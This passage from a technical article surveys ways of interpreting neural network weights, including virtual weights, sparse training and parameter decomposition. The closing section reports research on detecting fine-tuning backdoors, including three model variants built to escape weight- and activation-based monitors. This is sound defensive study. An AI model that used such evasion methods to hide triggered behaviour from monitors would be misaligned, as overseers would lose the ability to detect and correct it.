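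The model gets the word right by adding up the scores from several paths. The direct path from the input gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention heads to "ely", and the MLP layer to "ATION". "E" has the highest total because it scores fairly well on all three.

### Separating useful weights from interference

To identify interference, Turner and colleagues measured two properties of virtual weights. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. They define it as an estimate of the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight w that leads directly to a token's score, this is

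effectiveness = ½ w² · average of [s² p(1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the unit the weight comes from, and p is the probability the model gives the token. A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when one removes the weight. Harmful weights have negative helpfulness.

In the three-word model, "Los" gives "Obama", "Angeles" and "Kong" scores of 0.6, 1 and 0.8, which become probabilities of 0.27, 0.40 and 0.33. Removing the weight to "Kong" raises the probability of "Angeles" to 0.49 and lowers the loss by 0.20 nats (units based on natural logarithms). On this input, the weight's helpfulness is −0.20 and its effectiveness is about 0.07. A large virtual weight can still have little effect, because if another part of the model had already reduced the probability of "Kong" to one in a million, the same weight's effectiveness would be only 0.0000003.

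The weight for "utions" was harmful, and it was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". The most effective was the one for "T", followed by "E", and the other leading tokens were also plausible continuations in capital letters.

Large virtual weights are sometimes informative. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text lead to the Chinese full stop and to pieces of Chinese characters, and they are helpful. But the largest weights from a feature that responds to the ends of French words lead to Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moved the Arabic script weights down the list, but other harmful weights stayed mixed in with the helpful ones.

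The weights into a feature can also be misleading. One feature responds to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text. Information about position also reaches the feature through the attention heads, with nearly the opposite effect, so the two contributions add up to a roughly constant amount and neither set of weights explains when the feature is active. Its effective weights are more informative. They include strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens, which keep the feature from responding to those tokens in the same contexts.

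The researchers also measured the helpfulness of 1,111 virtual weights from across the model, using a billion tokens of text. Moderately effective weights could be helpful or harmful, while the most effective were all helpful. This makes sense because training puts strong pressure on the model to correct a harmful weight that often changes the output, but little pressure to correct one that rarely does.

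### How many virtual weights can one remove?

If most virtual weights were interference, deleting them might leave a model small enough to read. Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss on new text:

| Share removed | Virtual weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

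For comparison, the full model has a loss of 3.38, and guessing every token with equal probability gives 8.32. Removing the smallest virtual weights first did much more damage at every level. But 50 million connections are still far too many to read, even though this model has only one layer. Removing 99 per cent of the virtual weights left about as many numbers as the original model has weights, but made the predictions much worse.

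A better ranking probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 48 per cent were helpful on average. The researchers estimate that 2.4 per cent of the weights, or about 8 million, account for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, but reaching 99 per cent takes 13.6 per cent of them. These estimates ignore how removing one weight can change the effect of another. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for a simple description. The model might instead treat whole groups of tokens alike, such as those that end words. Researchers also look for better units by learning to split the weights into parts.

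Measuring effectiveness and helpfulness also takes a great deal of data. Turner and colleagues ran the model on 537 million tokens to estimate effectiveness, because the size of a weight did not reliably show whether it was useful. Needing this much data removes much of the original appeal of reading weights. Both measures are also averages over a set of texts, so a weight that matters only on inputs missing from those texts scores zero, as an irrelevant weight would. In the three-unit network at the start of this section, the weight of −500 has no effect on any test with x below 1,000, so filtering the weights by their effectiveness on those tests would delete the weight that reveals the hidden behaviour.

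### Describing features without a dataset

WeightLens, a method from Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, needs much less data. It describes a transcoder feature by the tokens that activate it, in three steps:

1. Multiply the feature's input weights by every token embedding, and keep tokens whose virtual weights are outliers (at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the average, depending on the model).
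2. Calculate the virtual weights from features in earlier layers. Where one is an outlier, add the tokens that describe the earlier feature.
3. Run the model on each of these tokens and keep only those that activate the feature.

The last step checks for interference by running the model on single tokens, so it needs no collection of texts. No language model has to write the descriptions, either. But training the transcoder still takes data.

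WeightLens found descriptions for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. The others mostly depend on context, so no single token reliably activates them. In Gemma and Llama, these features were especially common in the middle layers.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared the weight-based descriptions with ones based on the texts that activate each feature most, using about 250 features per layer and a language model as the judge. The weight-based descriptions generally made it easier to write new text that activated the feature. The activation-based ones did better on purity, which measures whether the feature stays inactive on unrelated text. A correct list of tokens can still leave out other things that activate the feature.

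Features for which WeightLens found no description also tended to get poor activation-based descriptions. The method therefore works best on the features that are easiest to describe, but it can describe those without a large dataset.

### Training with mostly zero weights

Another option is to prevent interference during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer entries, down to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then connects to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many of them.

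The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well.

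The circuit for closing a string has 12 units and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the output of the first neuron to find the mark and copies the output of the second to the end of the string. The main components of this circuit have only 41 connections in total, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit without examples of the task.

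Researchers correctly predicted a model's failure from its circuit for lists within lists. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal, and the model did start to close long nested lists with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. But this circuit would be hard to find without examples, because its components have hundreds of other connections.

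Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as equally capable dense models. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider improves this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to train the most advanced models this way.

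### Do the small circuits show what the model does?

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but a small circuit did not always reflect how the full model worked.

Drori searched for a circuit that continued a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 units that followed it more than 95 per cent of the time. A circuit for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 units. With so many units to choose from, the search can assemble a mechanism that the full model doesn't use.

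Another task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged …" with the pronoun for the person named first. In the examples Drori used to find circuits, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to that of the person named second. When both people had the same gender, many circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun. The full model chose correctly in 81 per cent of those cases, so it must have been using a different method.

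Drori sees these results as evidence of a flaw in the search for circuits, not against sparse training. Drori also replaced removed activations with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori suspects that averages might have given more faithful but larger circuits.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided circuits and studied one weight at a time. They removed a weight, found the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters. To test the rule, they put the weight back only where the rule applied. This had to undo at least 75 per cent of the damage, while putting the weight back everywhere else could undo at most 25 per cent. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text. They counted a weight as interpretable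 only if its rule reliably passed on ten new samples of text:

| Model | Interpretable nonzero weights |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | 0.4% |

One weight in Gao and colleagues' model mattered at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that responded to numbers had nine nonzero input weights, with separate weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. Such rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does. They refer only to nearby tokens, so they would miss a weight with a more abstract role. The percentages varied a lot depending on which of four language models wrote the rules, but the ranking of the four models being studied stayed the same.

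### Can sparse weights explain existing models?

These results apply to specially trained models. Gao and colleagues also tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary dense one by training the sparse model together with maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two models at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

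Deleting most of the weights from a trained network would take less compute, but it may not make the network's computation simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested this on image transformers. Deleting weights made the remaining ones more modular, but the circuits for recognising particular classes were no smaller. In the main comparison, they were larger than in the original network by 0.57 to 0.84 per cent of all units.

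## Can the weights be split into understandable parts?

Sparse training makes weights easier to read only in specially built models, and an existing model has far too many virtual weights to read. Parameter decomposition looks for better units in an existing model's weights. It writes the weights as a sum of parts, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Ideally, one could then explain a prediction by studying only those few parts.

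The earlier example of three features in two dimensions shows how this can work. The network compresses three feature strengths into two activations with the matrix

W =
( 1, −0.5, −0.5 )
( 0, 0.87, −0.87 )

and recovers the strengths by applying the transpose of W, followed by ReLU. Split W into three matrices, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. If only the first feature is present, the second and third matrices multiply zeros, so deleting them changes nothing.

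The transpose splits into three rows in the same way, though this relies on ReLU. The rows turn the activations (2, 0) into 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0. Deleting the second and third rows replaces each −1 with 0, so the output stays the same. Halving either row gives −0.5, which ReLU also sets to zero. On this input, the network needs only one part of each matrix, and removing any amount of the others, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged. Because W has rank two, standard methods such as singular value decomposition would split it into at most two parts and could not separate the three features.

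### From copies of the network to rank-one parts

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the first version, called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD is designed to split the network into simple parts that add up to the original weights, with as few parts as possible needed on each input. A simple part has a low rank and weights in few layers. Adding up to the original weights is a stricter requirement than matching the network's behaviour, since networks with different weights can behave identically.

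Each part in APD is a full set of weights, as large as the network. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each part influences the output. It then runs the network with only the most influential parts and trains them to reproduce the original output.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks. In Elhage and colleagues' model of five features in two dimensions, it found parts that pointed in almost the same directions as the columns of the weight matrix (average cosine 0.998) but were about 11 per cent shorter. A harder test used a network that approximates 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x) with only 50 neurons, so each neuron has to contribute to several functions. APD found a part for each function, although some parts also contained traces of a second function. Deleting half of the parts barely changed the output as long as the parts for the active inputs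 remained.

Several problems prevented its use on larger models. Storing a thousand parts takes a thousand times as much memory as storing the network. The researchers also had to choose in advance how many parts to keep. Finally, gradients can be poor estimates of the effect of removing a part.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

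W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

A subcomponent measures how far the incoming activations point along v and writes that amount in the direction u. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but each of its subcomponents needs only 1,536 numbers. A mechanism that has a rank above one or spans more than one layer appears as a group of subcomponents that are needed on the same inputs.

SPD replaces the gradient estimates with causal importance, a number g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. It should be possible to remove any fraction of a subcomponent without changing the output if g is 0, and none of it if g is 1. Small neural networks learn to predict g. During training, the method multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1 and compares the output with the original. A penalty keeps the predictions low, but if a prediction is too low for a subcomponent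 the network needs, random removal damages the output.

On the five-feature model, SPD found parts with the right directions and almost exactly the right lengths. The researchers then inserted a 2 × 2 identity matrix, which passes the activations on unchanged, in the middle of the model. They gave SPD 20 subcomponents for each matrix. It used five for the features and two for the identity matrix, and left the rest close to zero. APD failed on this modified model.

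The two methods gave different results for the 50-neuron network. APD split the output matrix into about 100 parts, one per function, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that act together as a single block. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that the SPD result is right and that the number of active parts in APD was badly chosen. But they were unsure beforehand what the right answer was, so this matrix wasn't an independent test of either method.

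### Why removal in any combination matters

A decomposition can explain nothing even if removing all the unimportant parts at once leaves the output the same. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an example that is a lookup table of the training data. For every training input, it has an invented part that gives the right output on that input and is called important only there. One more part, never called important, makes the total equal the original weights.

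Take a network with a single weight of 5, which returns 5x, and three training inputs, 1, 2 and 3. The lookup table has four parts:

| Part | Weight | Important on |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | x = 1 |
| Second | 5 | x = 2 |
| Third | 5 | x = 3 |
| Correction | −10 | nothing |

The weights add up to 5, and the network needs only one part on each input. At x = 2, the second part alone gives the right output, 10. If the first part is unimportant at x = 2, removing it should not change the output. But keeping it doubles the output to 20, so the decomposition fails. A decomposition with a single part of 5 passes.

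The stricter rule also counts parts as important when they cancel each other out. If one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it.

Another reason for the rule is that it lets explanations of single inputs combine. If five parts explain one prediction and eight explain another, a network with all these parts should still make both predictions.

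No one can test every combination of removals. SPD tests random ones, but a few harmful combinations among a huge number of harmless ones hardly affect the average. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition of a language model using only random removals, a deliberate search found combinations that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

### How adversarial decomposition works

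The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds such a search to the training. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to their four-layer, 67-million-weight language model. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents and left the embedding and unembedding whole. For each matrix, a remainder holds whatever the subcomponents don't yet account for, so that the total is always exact. Each training step works as follows:

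1. Run the original model on a batch of text and record the activations that enter each of the 24 matrices.
2. Give these activations to a second network, which predicts the causal importance g of every subcomponent at every token.
3. Keep a fraction m = g + (1 − g)r of each subcomponent, where r is between 0 and 1. If g is 1, m has to be 1. If g is 0, m can be anything from 0 to 1. The remainder always has g = 0.
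4. Run the model with the reduced matrices, once with random values of r and once with values that an optimiser has adjusted to do as much damage as possible.
5. Compare the outputs with the original model's, and adjust the subcomponents and the importance network to lower the total loss. The original model doesn't change.

The total loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
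| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output under the optimiser's removals | Mechanistic faithfulness |
| Random reconstruction | The same divergence under random removals | Mechanistic faithfulness |
| Importance | High values of g | Few parts per input |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens | Simple parts |
| Remainder | The squared entries of the remainder | Parts that add up to the original weights |

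The frequency term helps separate unrelated mechanisms that are combined in one subcomponent. If the network never uses the two mechanisms together, separating them doesn't reduce the importance term, because exactly one subcomponent is important either way. But it does reduce the frequency term, which is roughly s · log₂(1 + s) for a subcomponent that is fully important on s tokens of a batch. One subcomponent that is important on 500 tokens adds about 4,480, while two that are important on 250 tokens each add about 3,990 in total.

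The search for damaging removals can also be too strict. Suppose 100 unused parts each add interference to an output, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01, so that together they cancel. An optimiser that removes only the negative ones shifts the output by 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want this shift to make all 100 parts count as important, so when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the optimiser use the same removals for every text in a batch. This makes it harder to exploit accidental interference on a single text.

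### How much of the model do the parts capture?

The finished decomposition used 9,972 of its subcomponents. On average, 205 of these (about 2 per cent) had an importance above zero at each token, or between eight and nine per matrix.

The next table shows the model's loss when different selections of subcomponents replace the original matrices, always without the remainder. The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

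| Weights used | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random removal | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The small increases in loss matter because, late in training, a model needs a lot of computation to lower its loss slightly. A description that uses only the important subcomponents predicts text about as well as the model did an eighth of the way through its training. The description is missing part of what the model learned after that.

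The adversarial tests went worse. An optimiser that may change only what the importance network calls unimportant can still ruin the predictions if it takes enough steps:

| Steps taken by the optimiser | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, giving all 50,277 vocabulary entries the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. The decomposition therefore doesn't meet its own standard, which is to withstand removals in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training could make it much more robust, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. As a practical standard, they suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals people are likely to make when they study or edit the model.

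### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLP layers at once. Under standard training, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did for a given number of active units. This was true whether they counted active units per matrix, active units per MLP layer or the total number of weights in the active units.

This comparison favours VPD, because only VPD trains on the model's final output. The researchers therefore trained other transcoders on the final output too. They had to decide what each transcoder receives as its input. It can receive the original model's activations, or activations that already contain the errors of the transcoders before it. The table shows the increase in loss for transcoders that each replace one layer:

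| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD no longer had a general advantage, and the best transcoders beat it under the conditions they were trained for, but they did far worse under the other conditions. The transcoders trained with errors had evidently learned to correct for each other's mistakes as well as to imitate the layers. VPD's results hardly changed between conditions, which fits the claim that its parts belong to the model's own computation. But part of this stability may come from its training, which includes a huge variety of partial removals, some of which resemble both test conditions.

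The researchers also checked whether the subcomponents respond to coherent kinds of text. They gave a language model several passages on which a unit was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD subcomponents did about as well as standard transcoder features and better than features from transcoders trained on the final output. This comparison ignored importances below 0.1, and VPD scored much lower when they were included.

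### Does the decomposition depend on its size or its random seed?

In VPD, extra copies of a part add to the output whenever they are not removed. The rule about removal excludes the lookup table for this reason, and it should also prevent feature splitting.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter definition of "in use" than the one that gives 9,972), and reconstruction and sparsity hardly changed. Transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 features used nearly all of them.

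The researchers also looked for splitting by comparing the directions in which units write. Among the features of the smaller transcoder, 57 per cent had more than one close match in the larger one. For the smallest and largest VPD runs, the figure was 2.7 per cent. This low figure is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because VPD subcomponents from different runs often have no close match at all.

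That became clear when the researchers changed only the random seed. For each unit, they found the most similar one in another run and averaged the cosines:

| Method | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Single-layer transcoders, standard training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, standard training | 0.61 |
| VPD, directions read (v) | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written (u) | 0.48 |
| Single-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
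| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| Untrained VPD | 0.13 |

VPD was at least as reproducible as transcoders with the same kind of objective, but much less reproducible than standard transcoders. The average cosine for whole subcomponents was only 0.28. The cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines of their u and v directions, so it is high only when both directions match.

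Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, the low agreement between seeds isn't a defect, but a researcher couldn't call one run's subcomponents the network's mechanisms without qualification. For example, the SPD experiment split the identity matrix into two subcomponents, but any pair of perpendicular directions would have worked as well, and only the sum of the two subcomponents is meaningful. Grouping subcomponents that are needed together might solve this problem in the language model too, but agreement between seeds was also low for the groups the researchers tested, at 0.32.

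### Attention spread over several heads

VPD splits a layer's query matrix for all heads at once, so one subcomponent can have weights in several heads. In the second attention layer, every query and key subcomponent spanned more than one head.

Splitting W_Q and W_K also splits a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of subcomponents. If a is a query subcomponent and b is a key subcomponent, the pair contributes

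(v_a · x_i) (u_aᵀ R u_b) (v_b · x_j)

to the attention from token i to token j. Here R is the rotation that encodes the distance between the tokens, and u_a and u_b stand for the entries that belong to the head in question. The first and last factors are activations. The middle factor comes from the weights alone, so one can calculate it for any distance without running the model.

One pair of subcomponents had a large middle factor for nearby tokens in several heads. Both subcomponents were important on more than 96 per cent of tokens, so the pair apparently makes these heads attend to recent tokens by default. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by removing the query subcomponent. Attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query subcomponents had little effect.

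In another, more selective pair, the query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and the key subcomponent responds to "it". Together they pick out phrases such as "it is" or "it seems". The pair works mainly in one head and more weakly in a second. It is imprecise, since a verb late in a passage may attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

These examples support the view that a single head can be the wrong unit for explaining attention. However, they come mostly from one layer, and the researchers didn't trace how later layers use the information the heads collect.

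### Six parts or 150?

Bushnaq and colleagues then traced predictions through the whole model. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction, using two tests.

In the first test, they deleted everything outside the set. Six subcomponents were enough, and raised the probability of "her" to 0.895. These six form two readable paths. One carries the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other uses the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun. In the second test, an optimiser could restore any of the other subcomponents in part or in full, and the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005.

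When the researchers required the set to withstand this kind of interference during the search, it grew to 150 subcomponents, and an optimiser could still lower the probability to 0.443. The two readable paths still influenced the prediction most, but many of the other subcomponents seem to suppress competing predictions. The small circuit describes a way to produce "her" with the model's parts, but it leaves out much of what the full model does.

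The graph for "The prince lost his crown" had 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the graph for the princess. The shared subcomponents included the path from "lost", but the prince graph lacked the path that carries femaleness. In the original model, removing the last step of the femaleness path changed the top prediction for the princess from "her" to "his", so the model may treat male pronouns as the default.

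These graphs are incomplete explanations for another reason. They show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular text, but not the rule that connects them, so one still needs the original model to calculate the output.

### Editing the model by hand

Since subcomponents are pieces of the weights, one can edit them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third MLP layer that were important when the model was completing an emoticon such as ":)". They chose one and changed the direction it writes in, leaving the direction it reads unchanged:

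old part: u vᵀ
new part: u′ vᵀ

They pointed u′ opposite to the unembedding direction for "o", because v · x is negative on emoticons. When a colon starts an emoticon, the edited model tends to complete it as ":o", the surprised face. It mostly keeps its usual continuations after other colons.

The researchers compared this edit with LoRA, which learned the same change from examples. They measured side effects on the 20 tokens either side of each emoticon and on text in general. With 10 examples, LoRA had a better trade-off than the hand edit on the tokens near emoticons but a worse one on text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA was better on both.

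The edit therefore shows that a researcher can predict what changing a subcomponent will do, which is evidence for the interpretation. It doesn't show that decomposition is the best way to edit a model. The researchers say they chose an easy case, because few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons. They expect hand edits to be most useful where labelled examples are hard to get, or where people need to understand the change.

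### Do mechanisms add up in weight space?

All three methods assume that a network's mechanisms are vectors in weight space that add up to its weights. Braun and colleagues give several reasons for this. Training builds a network by repeatedly adding small changes to its weights, so weight space is a natural place to look for the mechanisms that result. A vector in weight space can do everything the network does, nothing at all, or something in between. It can also spread over many neurons, heads and layers. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue across several layers. Braun and colleagues contend that a single vector holds this fact, and that one could remove the vector without affecting inputs that don't need the fact.

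The assumption is open to dispute, because adding two networks' weights does not usually add their outputs. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by one weight and then by another. Mechanism A has weights 1 and 1 and returns x. Mechanism B has weights 2 and 2 and returns 4x. Adding their weights gives 3 and 3, so the combined network returns 9x instead of 5x. The extra 4x comes from multiplying A's first weight by B's second, and B's first by A's second.

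Defenders can reply that the method tests only whether removing a part changes the output on a given input, so it doesn't require the parts' outputs to add. Both parts in this example would count as important. In a wide network, the mechanisms can also read and write in nearly perpendicular directions, which keeps such cross-terms small. The three-feature example works because ReLU removes the remaining cross-terms.

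Removing a part by subtraction also moves the weights along a straight line, while the weights that give the right output can lie on a curve. For example, a ReLU unit with input weight 1 and output weight 3 contributes 3x for positive x, and so does one with input weight 3 and output weight 1. Halfway between them, both weights are 2 and the contribution is 4x. If removing a mechanism cleanly requires adjusting other weights at the same time, the mechanism will not correspond to any fixed part that can simply be subtracted.

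A network's symmetries are less of a problem. Multiplying a head's query matrix by an invertible matrix M turns each subcomponent uvᵀ into (Mu)vᵀ, but removing a subcomponent has the same effect as before if the keys are changed to match. But the measure of simplicity still depends on the architecture. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that APD can treat the same computation as more complex if a network spreads it over two layers.

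The experiments don't settle the dispute. The toy models mostly support the assumption, but the researchers chose them because they expected to find separate mechanisms in them. In the language model, random removal raises the loss by only 0.13, so most combinations of parts can be removed with fairly little harm. The failures under adversarial removal could mean that the method found the wrong parts, that harmless interference added up, or that the model's mechanisms don't add in this way. Bushnaq and colleagues report first tests that suggest subcomponents in MLP layers interact more simply than they might have, but they call this evidence far from definitive.

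### The method still needs data and activations

Although VPD decomposes weights, it needs a lot of text. The main run used 64 texts of 512 tokens at each of its 400,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens in total. The original model was trained on about 52 billion. The importance network takes as input the activations that enter all 24 matrices. Its dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model under study. The removal tests check its predictions, but nobody has explained how it makes them.

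Researchers also use activations to interpret the finished subcomponents. A language model labeled each subcomponent based on up to 30 passages on which that subcomponent was important.

The parts therefore depend on the text, as an SAE's features do. In the earlier example, the two-unit network has a third unit that switches on only above x = 1,000. If no training input is that large, the third unit's output weight of −500 still has to appear somewhere, because the parts must add up to the original weights. But nothing in the training favours giving it a part of its own. It could end up inside an unrelated part or in one that is never important, so the decomposition would preserve the hidden behaviour without making it visible.

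Before VPD, researchers had applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 small but not to a whole language model. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need a larger importance network, and deeper ones may need more adversarial steps. Decomposing a model for only a narrow set of texts would save computation, but it would separate only the parts that matter for those texts.

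## Which description works better for which task?

Many practical methods, such as parameter decomposition, use both weights and activations. Experiments on three tasks show what each description contributes. The tasks are finding what fine-tuning changed in a model, editing a fact a model has learned, and summarising a whole network so that another network can predict its properties.

### Finding what fine-tuning changed

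Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset) can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Someone who doesn't know the trigger will probably never see the behaviour, but they often have both the fine-tuned model and the original (the base model) and can compare them.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. They do this for two matrices in each layer, the ones that write the results of attention and the MLP to the residual stream. Singular value decomposition then splits each difference into a sum of rank-one matrices, the largest first:

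ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term reads along v and writes along u, like a subcomponent in parameter decomposition, and σ sets its strength. For example, a weight difference with rows (0, 3) and (0, 4) has only one term, with σ = 5, u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0, 1). The fine-tuned layer therefore adds (0.6, 0.8), multiplied by five times its second incoming activation, to what the original layer would output.

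Finding these directions requires only the weights, but using them to detect unusual text requires running the model on data and measuring its activations. Zhong and Raghunathan ran each model on ordinary chat transcripts and recorded how closely the residual stream lined up with 40 of these directions per layer. They then flagged any text whose alignment fell outside the usual range.

In eight of the nine combinations of trigger and training method tested, the monitor flagged 93 to 100 per cent of responses to triggered prompts, with false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary texts. In the ninth, it caught only 67 per cent, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also appeared in the ordinary transcripts.

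On five models with backdoors from reinforcement learning, the monitor detected at least 98.7 per cent of triggered prompts. A baseline that measured only the size of the difference between the two models' activations detected 97 and 96 per cent on two of the models, but 52, 20 and 12 per cent on the others. This baseline is fairly weak because it ignores the direction of the difference.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, made fuller use of activations. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through the original and fine-tuned models and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. To put this difference into words, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word and looked at which words the model predicted. They also used the difference to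 steer the fine-tuned model.

For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the predicted words included "culinary", although the web texts were unrelated to baking. The researchers gave such results to a language model, which could also send five prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of 33 test models. Without the activation results, it did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

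This success depends on how narrow the fine-tuning was. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, the language model could no longer reliably identify the subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace. The researchers suspect that a narrowly trained model learns to signal its subject all the time because doing so always helps during training.

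Internal access may not be necessary. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared only the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens. They counted how often each token was among those whose scores rose most on ordinary text. This method found more relevant tokens than Minder and colleagues' method at every mixing ratio they tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data.

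### The methods on the same backdoors

These studies used different models and measures of success, so their numbers aren't comparable. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested all three approaches on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. It converted each method's results into a ranking of 72,558 words and checked how high a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked.

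The simplest way to turn a direction into words is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding as if the remaining layers did nothing. The J++-lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates what those layers do to it on average. Fitting this matrix requires some text and a set of labelled tasks, so the weight-based method, which otherwise needs no data, needs some when it uses this lens.

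One model mentioned whales whenever a prompt contained the trigger. The researchers also made three versions designed to escape detection:

- They penalised one during training for giving whale words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent.
- They reordered and rescaled the hidden units of another, which leaves its function exactly the same.
- They fine-tuned the third only in the matrices that read from the residual stream, so the matrices that the weight method compares did not change.

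This table gives the rank of the best-placed whale word, where 1 is the top of the list:

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Penalised traces | Reordered units | Only reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
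| Outputs | 1 | Below 8,500 | 1 | 1 |

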